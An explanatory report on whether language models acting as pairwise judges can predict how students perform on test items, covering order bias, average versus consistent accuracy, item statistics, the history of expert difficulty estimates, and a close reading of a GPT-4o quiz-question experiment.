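# Can language models that compare test questions predict how students perform on them?

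## Pairwise judges and the statistics of a test question

Testing specialists call a single test question, including any answer options, an item. A multiple-choice item has a stem that sets out the problem, a key, which is the correct option, and several distractors, which are the wrong ones. *ItemSight*, a report on software for analysing such items, has a typical example. The stem describes a 25-year-old man with sudden chest pain and a collapsed right lung. The key is spontaneous pneumothorax, and the distractors are pulmonary embolism, heart attack and asthma.

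The quality of an item depends partly on how people answer it. It may be far harder than its writer expected, or weak students may do as well on it as strong ones. Test makers usually learn this by pretesting, which means giving new items to a sample of test-takers and computing statistics from their answers. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes pretesting as costly and time-consuming. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) points out that, for high-stakes exams, people who see an item in pretesting may also pass it on.

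A language model might offer a shortcut, since it can read two items in seconds and choose the one that better meets a stated requirement, such as being easier. A model used this way is called a pairwise judge. To test whether its choices match how students later perform, researchers need a fair way to score the judge and an exact way to measure each item.

### What the judge receives

In *QG-SMS*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) built a simple pairwise judge. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the content of a lecture and two quiz questions about it, and asked which question better met a requirement. One requirement was "the question that is easier to answer". Others asked for the question that better separates high-performing from low-performing students, or the one with more effective distractors. The team had real students' answers to every question, so it could check each of GPT-4o's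 choices against them.

Xiong and colleagues wrote a more detailed prompt for items from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. They told each model to act as an examinee and showed it both items with their options and correct answers. They also defined "harder" as "fewer examinees answer it correctly", since a model could otherwise take it to mean longer, more advanced or more laborious to reason through. Because examinees can see pictures that the model cannot, the prompt told the model not to count a missing picture as a difficulty. The model then had to explain what makes one item harder and finish by naming A or B.

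Each verdict orders only two items, but combining many verdicts can place hundreds of items on one scale. An item's position on that scale is its Bradley-Terry score.

### Why each pair needs two readings

A model's choice can depend on which item it reads first. Both research teams therefore presented every pair twice, once in each order. The model's verdict is consistent only if it picks the same item both times.

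How often this happens varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and measured how far each one was from choosing each position half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B by 19. The Qwen model also gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge's verdicts can be highly repeatable and still strongly favour one position.

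Newer models are generally less affected by the order of the options. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that the effect had nearly disappeared in five models from 2026. Swapping two chatbot answers changed at most 6% of these models' verdicts, beyond the changes seen when the same prompt was repeated, compared with 37% and 21% for two older judges. It is too early to call the problem solved, though. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts of four judges. The six models that Xiong and colleagues tested on the medical items contradicted themselves on 14% to 31% of pairs. All six were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

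Some contradictions occur because a model may answer differently the second time, even when the order stays the same. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) separates these contradictions from those caused by order, for judges of edited images. One model, Qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped but only 10.5% when the same request was repeated, so most of its contradictions came from the order.

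Researchers also can't ask once and subtract a fixed amount for a model's lean toward one position, because the lean can change direction with the material. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had several models compare school texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it chose the first text in 97% of cases for the school texts and in 3% for the essays.

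Brocai and Becker also found that contradictions were concentrated in close pairs, where the two texts had similar human ratings, as expected of a judge that can detect quality but not fine differences in it. On the medical items, Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the gap in real difficulty widened, but the models did not become systematically more consistent, possibly because differences in student results don't always correspond to differences a model can detect in the text.

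### Average accuracy and consistent accuracy

Two scores are in common use. Average accuracy (AA) is the share of a judge's choices that are right, averaged over both orders. Consistent accuracy (CA) is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders.

A short calculation connects them. On any pair the judge is right twice, wrong twice, or contradicts itself. Call the shares of these pairs CA, W and I. A contradiction means that the judge picked each item once, and as only one of the items is the correct choice, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Pairs in the CA group therefore yield two right verdicts out of two, contradictory pairs yield one, and pairs in the W group yield none:

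AA = (2 × CA + 1 × I + 0 × W) / 2 = CA + I/2

The figures of Xiong and colleagues allow a check. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave the same answer in both orders on 82.6% of the USMLE pairs, and it was right on 66.8% of those. Its CA is then 0.826 × 0.668, or 55.2%. It contradicted itself on the other 17.4%, and half of that is 8.7%. The sum is 63.9%, which is the overall accuracy they report. (The 66.8% is easy to mistake for CA. It leaves the contradictory pairs out of the count altogether, so it comes out higher.)

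Half credit for a contradiction also seems about right, because a judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped is close to guessing. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared pairs of chatbot answers with a known better answer. Their verdicts in the original order were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order did not change the verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did.

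To read either score one has to know what a judge with no information at all would get. Three imaginary judges show the range:

| Uninformed judge | Right in both orders (CA) | Contradictory (I) | Wrong in both orders (W) | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the item it reads first | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the item that comes first in the alphabet | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

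The figures for the coin and the alphabet are expected values over many pairs. The alphabetical judge is useless even though it never contradicts itself. All three judges get an AA of 50%, but their CA ranges from 0% to 50%. More generally, an uninformed judge that contradicts itself on a share I of pairs should reach a CA of (1 − I)/2. The expected AA from guessing is therefore always 50%, while the expected CA depends on the judge's stability, so a CA below 50% does not mean that a judge did worse than chance.

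A model with a lower CA can therefore be further above chance than one with a higher CA. Gemma 3 27B, an older Google model, reached a CA of about 44% on the PANCE items, but it was so stable that a judge with no information and the same stability would have got 41%. GPT-4o had a CA of only 32% when Nguyen and colleagues asked it to explain itself before naming the easier of two quiz questions. Its AA was 62%, so it contradicted itself on 59% of pairs (I = 2 × (AA − CA)), which puts the guessing level at 21%, well below its CA. The two models judged different pairs, so these results don't show which is better, but they do show why CA should be read alongside AA.

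Two prompts can also produce similar AA but very different consistency. On the same quiz questions, GPT-4o had an AA of 64% without the explanation and 62% with it. But without the explanation, its CA was 51% and it contradicted itself on only 26% of pairs. Asking for reasons made the model far less consistent, which AA alone would not have shown.

A test that uses only one order can be badly misleading. Lukassen and colleagues noticed that the benchmark they were building on always listed the better answer first, so a judge that tended to choose the first answer would have looked accurate. They shuffled the order before using the benchmark.

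### Three statistics from students' answers

The correct choice for each pair comes from an outcome, a quantity researchers compute from what real students did. Three outcomes matter most here.

Proportion correct is the simplest:

p = (number of students who answered the item correctly) / (number who attempted it)

Many papers call p the difficulty index, which can be confusing because a high value means an easy item. *Inclusion of MCQs written by radiology residents in their annual evaluation* classifies items with p above 0.70 as easy and those below 0.30 as difficult.

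Discrimination expresses how well an item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The usual measure is the correlation between success on the item (X, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one) and the total test score (T):

r = Cov(X, T) / (σX × σT)

Here Cov is the covariance and σ a standard deviation. Because X takes only two values, the same number comes out of a formula that is easier to picture:

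r = (M1 − M0) × √(p × (1 − p)) / σT

M1 is the average total score of the students who got the item right, and M0 is the average for those who got it wrong. If the two averages are equal, r is zero. If the students who got the item right did worse overall, r is negative, which is often a sign of a flawed item. The radiology paper treats values above 0.20 as good and values below 0.10 as very poor. When everybody answers correctly, or nobody does, there is only one group, so r is undefined.

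Distractor efficiency is the number, or sometimes the percentage, of an item's distractors that at least 5% of test-takers chose. A distractor that almost nobody picks does not help test what students know, and an item with three of them has an almost obvious answer.

An item can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Quality of multiple-choice questions in medical internship qualification examination* covers a 120-item exam in Ethiopia. Average difficulty looked acceptable, with 58% of answers correct, but average discrimination was only 0.08, and it was negative for 37 items. Of the 407 distractors, 216 reached the 5% mark.

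Nguyen and colleagues used these statistics to choose which pairs to show their judge, keeping a pair only if the two questions differed by at least 0.15 in proportion correct or in discrimination, or by at least two effective distractors. Xiong and colleagues paired items without looking at their difficulty, so their pairs include near-ties. Near-ties make an accuracy of 64% harder to reach, so scores from the two studies should not be ranked together.

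### Two items and ten students

Suppose that ten students sit a physics test of 20 items, and that these are two of them.

The mountain item reads, "A cook high in the mountains finds that potatoes take longer to soften in boiling water. Why?" The correct answer is that water boils at a lower temperature there. The distractors are that thin air makes the flame cooler, that gravity is weaker, and that mountain potatoes have thicker skins.

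The steam item reads, "The figure from the lesson for turning one kilogram of boiling water into steam, in kilojoules, is which?" The correct answer is 2,260, and the distractors are 4.2, 100 and 334.

The mountain item is clearly better worded, and it asks students to apply an idea. The steam item is clumsy and asks for a number from memory. The students answer as follows:

| Student | Total score (of 20) | Mountain item | Steam item |
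|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | right | right |
| 2 | 17 | right | right |
| 3 | 16 | flame | right |
| 4 | 14 | right | right |
| 5 | 13 | flame | 334 |
| 6 | 11 | right | right |
| 7 | 10 | flame | 334 |
| 8 | 8 | right | right |
| 9 | 7 | right | 4.2 |
| 10 | 6 | gravity | 100 |

Six out of ten students get each item right, so both items have a proportion correct of 0.60 and are equally difficult.

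For discrimination, the total scores have a standard deviation of 4.05, and √(0.6 × 0.4) is 0.49. Students who got the mountain item right averaged 12.5 on the test, and those who got it wrong averaged 11.25:

r = (12.5 − 11.25) × 0.49 / 4.05 = 0.15

For the steam item the averages are 14 and 9:

r = (14 − 9) × 0.49 / 4.05 = 0.60

With ten students, a distractor is effective if just one student chooses it, because one student is 10% of the group and the threshold is 5%. No one chose the potato skins distractor, so the mountain item has a distractor efficiency of 2, compared with 3 for the steam item.

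One possible reason is that two of the weaker students knew about mountain cooking from a camping trip, while a strong one reasoned her way to the answer about a cooler flame. Students could not answer the steam item from everyday experience like this. Its distractors include other figures from the same lessons (334 is for melting a kilogram of ice, 4.2 for warming a kilogram of water by one degree), and only students who had followed the lessons could tell them apart.

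Each item counts towards the total score, which raises its correlation with the total. Chen and colleagues avoid this in their own calculations from language models' answers by correlating success on an item with the score on all the other items. This correction lowers discrimination to 0.03 for the mountain item and 0.52 for the steam item. It matters less on longer tests.

Nguyen and colleagues report a real case of the same kind. They used ChatEval, a method in which a model debates with itself in several expert roles, to compare two questions from a lecture on computer vision. It chose the question that required students to apply a concept over the one that asked them to recall a fact. Its stated reason was that applying a concept separates students better, but in the students' answers, the application question had the lower discrimination.

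### Rasch difficulty and validity

Proportion correct depends on who sat the test, so the same item looks easier in a stronger class. The Rasch model deals with this by giving each student an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on a common scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. A higher b means a harder item, so b runs in the opposite direction to proportion correct. In a companion study, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), b ranges from −2.87 to 2.75 across 370 PANCE items. A candidate with θ = 0 would have about a 95% chance of getting the easiest item right and a 6% chance on the hardest. The model assumes that all items separate students equally sharply, so b does not measure discrimination.

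Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a proposed interpretation or use of test scores. The steam item's discrimination of 0.60 is some evidence that the item belongs in this test, but it doesn't show whether a physics test should reward remembering a figure.

### Before the test and after it

Testing specialists distinguish the analysis they do before an exam from the analysis they do afterwards. Beforehand, a teacher or subject expert can decide whether an item covers the right topic by comparing its text with the syllabus. Difficulty, discrimination and distractor efficiency can only be calculated afterwards, because they depend on how a particular group of people answers the item. A pairwise judge that picks the easier of two new items is therefore predicting how students will answer them, usually given only the items and the name of the exam or the content of the lecture.

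## Why agreement with human raters does not settle the matter

Comparing a judge with a handful of human raters is quick. Comparing it with outcomes means waiting until students have sat the test. It is therefore tempting to use the raters as a stepping stone:

1. The judge agrees with human raters.
2. The raters' judgements track outcomes.
3. So the judge predicts outcomes.

The evidence for the first two statements is mixed, and the third would not follow even if both were true.

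### Do judges agree with raters?

Pairwise judging is much older than language models. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone used it to scale qualities that have no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes, as *Standard maintaining by expert judgment on multiple-choice tests* (Curcin, Black and Bramley, 2009) recounts. Language models became widely used as judges after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues had them choose between chatbot answers. According to *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026), the early work found substantial agreement with human preferences in some settings, but also systematic biases.

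One result from 2024 looks like strong support for the first step. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, gave German reading items to six native speakers and to GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4's average agreement with the six people was 0.724. The people's average agreement with one another was 0.683. (One of the six scored 0.729, so GPT-4 would have come second in a group of seven.)

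But these figures are about the answers to the items. The annotators and GPT-4 read a short news text and marked each answer option as true or false, and anyone who understands the text will mark mostly the same options. The result shows that GPT-4 could read the texts about as well as the annotators, but it does not show whether they would agree on which items are good or bad.

The annotators also rated the quality of the items from 1 to 5. Before seeing each text, they had tried to guess the answers to some of its items. A good reading item is hard to guess beforehand and easy to answer afterwards, and the rating instructions listed both qualities. Items that people could answer after reading did get higher ratings, but Säuberli and Clematide saw no clear relationship between the ratings and how hard the items were to guess. GPT-4's items received the top rating 84 times out of 180, more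 often than items written by people, although they were easier to guess. A judge that reproduced these ratings perfectly would be just as poor at identifying items that can be guessed without the text.

Agreement about difficulty can be quite weak. Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, review a 2025 study by Ballon, Algaba and Verbeken, who turned models' pairwise choices into a difficulty scale and compared it with human raters' estimates. The rank correlations were between 0.16 and 0.56. (A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same things. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.)

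Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, also object to starting with agreement, because they argue that similar scores don't show that a judge works as a measuring instrument. They studied judges of summaries, chatbot answers and images, and propose testing stability first. Their procedure adds typing errors or line breaks to the judge's prompt, or swaps a few words for synonyms, and checks whether the judge still measures in the same way. It also estimates how much of the variation in the judge's scores reflects real differences between the things being scored, and requires at least 70%. Only a judge that passes both tests is then compared with people.

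### Machine-written items against real SAT items

Researchers sometimes leave the raters out and treat the judge's scores as a measure of quality in their own right. An took 1,071 multiple-choice maths items from the official question bank of the SAT, an American college admission test. Two small, cheap models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote a new item to match every real one in topic and intended difficulty. The same two models then scored all three sets on 24 criteria, from 1 to 5, without knowing where an item came from. These were the average scores:

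| Judge | Real SAT items | Written by Gemini | Written by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.80 | 4.89 | 4.82 |
| GPT-5-nano | 4.64 | 4.68 | 4.66 |

Both judges scored the machine-written items slightly higher than the real ones, by 0.02 to 0.09 points. These gaps are too small to mean much, because switching judges changes every set's score by at least 0.16 points. The judges were also scoring their own work, using a rubric that An had developed with AI help.

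Part of the gap also comes from a technical fault. Some SAT items refer to a graph or table that was lost when a model converted the original files to text, and Gemini apparently mistook these references for invented content. It gave the real items 4.18 for avoiding unsupported claims and 4.32 for matching the textbook passage, compared with about 4.9 on both for the machine-written sets. Without those two criteria, Gemini's averages are 4.85 for the real items, 4.89 for its own and 4.82 for GPT's, so the real items move ahead of GPT's.

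No human panel rated the items, and no students answered them. That matters most for criteria such as whether the wrong options, or distractors, are plausible. Both judges found the distractors in the machine-written items more plausible than those in the real SAT items, but a distractor's plausibility depends on how students see it. An lists expert raters and a trial with real students among the remaining steps.

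### How well experts predict difficulty

Researchers have studied the second step for much longer, because exam boards have wanted to avoid pretesting since at least the 1940s. Some asked experts to estimate what proportion of all students would answer each item correctly. Others studied standard setting, in which a panel estimates how a candidate who only just deserves to pass would do on each item, and adds up the estimates to get a pass mark. The best-known version is the Angoff method.

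In the studies that Kolesnikova and colleagues review, correlations between experts' judgements and real difficulty run from almost zero to above 0.8. The correlation depends heavily on whether the researchers averaged several experts' estimates. In a 1953 study by Lorge and Kruglov, individual judges' estimates correlated with the real results at 0.40 to 0.85, and averaged estimates at 0.80 to 0.87. In 1982, Thorndike found correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 for pooled judgements. Standard-setting studies from the same decade were less encouraging. Melican, Mills and Plake found correlations of 0.04 to 0.54, and Cross and colleagues found 0.03 to 0.80 for individual judges.

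Knowing a subject does not guarantee accurate estimates of how hard students will find questions about it. In 2025, Zotos and colleagues asked language models to estimate the difficulty of university exam questions on neural networks and machine learning. The models' estimates had rank correlations of only 0.05 to 0.35 with the real results, and the professors did worse.

Averaging helps because it cancels errors peculiar to one person. *Maintaining test standards by expert judgement of item difficulty* (Bramley and Wilson, 2016) lists three more conditions under which experts tend to do better: they are properly trained, have some real results to anchor their judgements, and compare items instead of estimating each one separately.

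The evidence for anchoring needs careful interpretation. In a 2008 study by Clauser and colleagues, the correlation between experts' estimates and real results rose from 0.34 to 0.66 after the experts saw performance data. But the data covered the same items they were estimating, so the increase is weak evidence that they would predict results on new items better. In Lorge and Kruglov's 1953 study, judges who had extra information did only slightly better than those without it.

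Estimates can also be poor despite a high correlation. In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) asked 26 teachers how their own students would do on a 50-item science test. The correlation was about 0.78 according to Kolesnikova and colleagues, yet Impara and Plake concluded that the teachers' accuracy was not high. A correlation does not show whether the estimates are all too high or too low. A pairwise judge would avoid that particular error, since it only has to get the order right.

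*Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* (Attali, Saldivia and colleagues, 2014) describes most earlier results from rating items separately as disappointing, which is one reason to ask experts to compare items instead. Its judges ranked SAT maths items in sets of seven and were reasonably successful, with a median correlation of about 0.8 between their rankings and the items' real difficulty.

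Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, is much less optimistic. Benton checked experts' comparisons of items from six maths papers for the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England sit at 16, against the results of more than 5,000 candidates per paper. The correlations were between 0.26 and 0.57. For reference, Benton also drew random candidates and checked how well their marks alone predicted everyone else's results. On average, the experts' comparisons predicted the results about as well as one student's marks did, and the marks of five students were almost certain to predict them better.

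Benton also explains that the published correlations vary so much because they rise when a test's items differ widely in difficulty. Adding a few sums with single-digit numbers to a GCSE paper would raise the experts' correlation, because anyone can see that those items are easier, but the experts would be no better at judging the rest. The typical error in predicting an item's result is more informative. For the SAT sets, which had a correlation of 0.8, it was 19 percentage points. For a test on road haulage, where Curcin and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.18, it was 17 points. The road haulage experts' judgements allowed slightly better predictions despite the much lower correlation, because the items differed less in difficulty.

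### Experts who agree with each other and are wrong

If experts disagreed whenever they were wrong, their agreement would at least serve as a warning light. Two studies show that it does not.

In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (1983), Bejar had four experienced test developers rate the difficulty of questions from a multiple-choice test of written English over seven three-hour training sessions. In the first three sessions, their combined ratings correlated with real difficulty at less than 0.50. By the final session, their ratings agreed closely with one another, with a reliability of 0.95 on one set of 50 items and 0.91 on another (1 would be perfect). But the ratings' correlation with real difficulty was still below about 0.80, the level Bejar thought necessary before ratings could replace pretesting.

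Some of that consistency was probably artificial. The developers discussed each item before rating it, and all had the same list of average difficulties for each type of grammatical error. Bejar suggested that adding raters could in principle close the gap, at a cost. That seems doubtful, because a reliability above 0.9 leaves little random error to average out. If the new raters behaved like the first four, even an unlimited number of them would raise the correlation by only about 5%.

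Curcin and colleagues found a starker case when judges ranked multiple-choice items by difficulty, four at a time, for two English vocational qualifications. The judges were about equally consistent on both, with reliabilities of 0.88 or 0.89, although these figures are probably somewhat too high. The rank correlations with actual difficulty were between 0.34 and 0.63 for office administration. For road haulage and passenger transport, they were 0.26 on one paper and 0.18 on another. On a third paper, which the judges assessed twice, they were −0.23 the first time and 0.06 the second.

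In one round, the transport judges compared pairs of items whose proportion correct differed by 30 to 64 percentage points. They correctly chose the harder item 47% of the time. The administration judges were right on 72% to 75% of their most widely separated pairs. An exam board could not have used the judges' consistency to tell which panel to trust.

### Why two correlations do not make a third

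Even if the first two steps both hold for some set of items, a judge can agree with the raters on most pairs and still do no better than chance. Suppose the judge agrees with the raters on 80% of pairs, and the raters choose the right item on 70%. Whenever the judge and the raters disagree, exactly one of them is right. The judge's accuracy is therefore only 50% if all the disagreements fall on pairs that the raters got right, but 90% if they all fall on pairs that the raters got wrong.

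Correlations work the same way. Let J be the judge's scores for a set of items, R the raters' scores and O the outcome, all rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the correlation between J and R, and b the correlation between R and O. Both J and O then consist of a part that follows the raters and a remainder that has no correlation with them:

J = aR + e

O = bR + f

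The remainder e has a variance of 1 − a², and f has a variance of 1 − b². Multiplying the two lines and averaging over all the items gives the correlation between judge and outcome. The terms that combine R with e or f average out to zero, which leaves:

r(J, O) = ab + c × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here c is the correlation between the two remainders. It shows whether the judge, when it departs from the raters, departs in the direction of the real results or away from them. Knowing a and b does not pin down c, which can be anything from −1 to 1. So the correlation between judge and outcome can lie anywhere in this range:

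ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r(J, O) ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose a judge correlates with the raters at 0.8, and the raters correlate with the outcome at 0.5. Then ab is 0.40 and the square root is √(0.36 × 0.75), or 0.52, so the judge's correlation with the outcome can be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. The bound also holds for rank correlations, which are ordinary correlations between ranks, and it would apply equally to the correlation between ratings of teaching and how much students learn.

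| Judge and raters (a) | Raters and outcome (b) | Lowest possible | If c = 0 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.50 | −0.44 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Suppose a model's difficulty judgments have a positive correlation a with human ratings, and those ratings have a positive correlation b with the questions' actual difficulty for students. The model's judgments are certain to correlate positively with actual difficulty only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If b is 0.5, a must be more than about 0.87.

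A judge can agree closely with human raters without predicting difficulty at all. Suppose the raters' sense of difficulty mixes two unrelated things: how hard an item really is, with a weight of 0.5, and how complicated its wording looks, with a weight of 0.87. Their ratings then correlate with real difficulty at 0.5. A judge that responds only to the wording agrees with the raters at 0.87, which most people would call excellent, but its correlation with real difficulty is zero. Another judge, which responds only to real difficulty, predicts it perfectly but agrees with the raters at just 0.5. Choosing between the two by their agreement with raters would therefore select the judge that can't predict difficulty.

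### When a judge inherits the raters' errors

A judge that reproduces the raters' scores exactly also reproduces their errors, so its correlation with the outcome equals theirs. Training a judge to imitate raters moves it towards exact agreement, so if the raters' scores correlate with the outcome at only 0.5, the judge's correlation will end up close to 0.5.

Two ways of judging can go wrong together because they depend on the same features of an item, even if neither imitates the other. For the transport paper of March 2009, Curcin and colleagues had both rankings and ordinary Angoff estimates from largely the same pool of experts. The two correlated at 0.84. The Angoff estimates correlated with real difficulty at 0.30, and the rankings at 0.18. The correlation between the two methods is still 0.84 after controlling for real difficulty. The methods therefore largely agreed on which items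 were hard, but almost none of that agreement came from how hard the items were for candidates.

If the judge departs from the raters at random, c is zero and the judge's correlation with the outcome is the product ab. The judge then repeats the raters' errors in diluted form and adds noise of its own. In Bramley and Wilson's study, two senior chemistry examiners estimated how candidates on the borderline of grade A, the top grade studied, would do on each of 33 questions. Their estimates correlated with each other at 0.60, and the second examiner's correlated with the real results at 0.66. If the first examiner stands in for the judge and the second for the raters, the product is 0.40, close to the first examiner's actual correlation with the results of 0.41. But the product is not a reliable estimate. For candidates on the borderline of grade E, it was 0.59, while the first examiner's actual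 correlation was 0.72.

A judge can also do better than the raters if it disagrees with them mostly where they are wrong, for instance because it has learned which mistakes students commonly make. A judge that disagreed with the professors whom Zotos and colleagues tested might have been wrong, but it might also have been right more often than they were. A measure of agreement would have lowered its score in either case.

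Even the wide range in the formula assumes that a and b come from the same items and the same ratings, which is rarely true in practice. The agreement of 0.724 concerns answers to German reading items, while the correlations above 0.8 come from experts estimating the difficulty of quite different tests. As Benton's point about easy and hard items implies, either correlation can also change considerably when the selection of items changes. To obtain b for the items in question, a researcher needs students' results on those items, and can then compare the judge with those results directly, without the raters.

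## One experiment on topic coverage and student results

Nguyen and colleagues used no raters in their main experiment and compared GPT-4o's choices directly with students' answers. They also gave the model an easier task, topic coverage, in which it had to pick which of two questions was about a given topic. Unlike difficulty, discrimination or distractor efficiency, topic coverage can be judged from the two questions alone. The experiment therefore shows how much less accurate the model is when the answer isn't in the text.

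### Where the students' answers came from

The answers came from two public datasets. The smaller one comes from *EduAgent* (Xu, Zhang and Qin, 2024) and contains quiz results from about 310 people. Xu, Hu and colleagues had recruited them for an earlier experiment, *Peer attention enhances student learning* (2023), through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. They were adults with an average age of 29, and the researchers avoided anyone who already knew the subject well. Each person watched one of five short videos about AI and then answered 11 or 12 questions, so only about 62 people answered each question. Some viewers saw red rectangles on the slides, marking where earlier viewers had looked. These viewers averaged 69.6%, compared with 63.0% for the rest.

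The larger dataset, *DBE-KT22* (Abdelrahman, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2022), contains 167,222 answers from 1,361 students in a relational databases course at the Australian National University. They answered 212 multiple-choice questions, with nearly 800 answers per question. The students were practising rather than sitting an exam, so they worked through weekly sets at their own pace and could open a hint on about two-thirds of the questions. Nguyen and colleagues had no information on which wrong options these students chose, so they could use the dataset for difficulty and discrimination but not for distractors.

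### How the team built the pairs

Both questions in an EduAgent pair come from the same lecture. Two quizzes of 11 questions and three of 12 produce 308 such pairs, so the EduAgent part of the benchmark contains only 58 questions.

Of the 308 pairs, 124 differed by at least 0.15 in proportion correct, 61 (about a fifth) differed by at least 0.15 in discrimination, and 75 differed by at least two effective distractors. Pairs below each minimum were left out of that comparison. A teacher choosing between two questions would often face one of these closer pairs, and the judge would probably do worse on them. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the minimum gap for difficulty, the accuracy of every prompt rose as the gap widened.

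For topic coverage, the team picked one question from each pair at random and asked GPT-4o which of the two covered that question's topic. The paper says the questions in each of the 217 EduAgent pairs came from the same section of a lecture, but it also uses the section as the topic. These statements can't both be true, because both questions would then be on topic and no judge could do well. The paired questions probably came from different sections, which would make the task very easy. The database pairs were deliberately harder, because the two questions shared at least one topic and GPT-4o had to choose by the one topic on which they differed.

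GPT-4o also received less material for the database questions. For EduAgent it received the lecture transcript and slide descriptions, but for the database course it received only the topic names and short descriptions of the topics.

### Six ways of asking

The team prompted GPT-4o in six ways:

- **Plain choice:** it names the better question and gives no explanation.
- **Reasons first:** it explains its thinking and then chooses.
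- **Own criteria:** it writes a list of criteria for a good question and then applies them.
- **Own example:** it writes a question that would meet the requirement and uses it as a reference.
- **Both orders:** it gives a reasoned verdict in each order and, if the two conflict, makes a final decision with both sets of reasons in view.
- **Debate:** it argues the pair out with itself, using ChatEval.

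These are the results on EduAgent, with average accuracy (AA) before the slash and consistent accuracy (CA) after it, in per cent:

| Prompt | Topic coverage (217 pairs) | Difficulty (124) | Discrimination (61) | Distractors (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 96.5 / 95.4 | 63.7 / 50.8 | 63.1 / 49.2 | 73.3 / 64.0 |
| Reasons first | 95.4 / 92.6 | 61.7 / 32.3 | 59.8 / 32.8 | 60.0 / 28.0 |
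| Own criteria | 97.7 / 97.7 | 65.3 / 53.2 | 65.6 / 50.8 | 72.0 / 62.7 |
| Own example | 97.0 / 96.3 | 66.5 / 51.6 | 62.3 / 45.9 | 69.3 / 56.0 |
| Both orders | 95.9 / 95.9 | 66.5 / 54.8 | 64.8 / 45.9 | 68.0 / 53.3 |
| Debate | 96.8 / 95.9 | 69.0 / 51.6 | 54.9 / 42.6 | 69.3 / 56.0 |
| Mean | 96.5 / 95.6 | 65.5 / 49.1 | 61.7 / 44.5 | 68.7 / 53.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues lead with the mean CA figures, which were 95.6% on topic coverage, 49.1% on difficulty, 44.5% on discrimination and 53.3% on distractors. The judges did do worse on the last three, but not as badly as these figures suggest. A CA of 49.1% is better than chance, because guessing with the same amount of self-contradiction would give only about 34%. Mean AA, for which guessing always gives 50%, was 65.5% on difficulty.

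The gap between topic coverage and the student-based measures is also smaller on the database questions, where the mean CA was 70.7% for topic coverage, 49.3% for difficulty and 45.9% for discrimination. The two student-based scores barely changed from EduAgent, while topic coverage fell 25 points once the topics were closer together. The 95.6% for topic coverage on EduAgent was therefore due in good part to how easy that version of the task was.

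No prompt was reliably the best. The debate had the highest AA of the six for difficulty on both datasets, and for discrimination on the database questions, but the lowest for discrimination on EduAgent. The team also tested whether each of the five longer prompts had a higher CA than the plain one. Of the 25 comparisons involving student results, only one passed their lenient threshold of p < 0.1, which was the debate on the difficulty of database questions (p = 0.007). If the longer prompts made no difference, two or three of the 25 could pass by luck. (The paper's own method, which has GPT-4o imagine a class of students before choosing, did pass on difficulty in both datasets and on distractors.)

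### An "apply" question against a "recall" question

The two computer vision questions mentioned earlier show how GPT-4o went wrong on discrimination. In the application question, viewers had to choose which combination of four tasks may use computer vision: checking product surfaces with a camera, estimating the freshness of apples from pictures, detecting a speeding car with a camera, and recognising who is speaking in an audio clip. The recall question asks what error rate a University of Toronto team achieved in image classification in 2012. The options are 6.4%, 10.4%, 12.4% and 16.4%, and the lecture gives 16.4%.

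Here, every prompt that asked GPT-4o for reasons, including the debate, led it to choose the application question, although the recall question had the higher discrimination in the viewers' answers.

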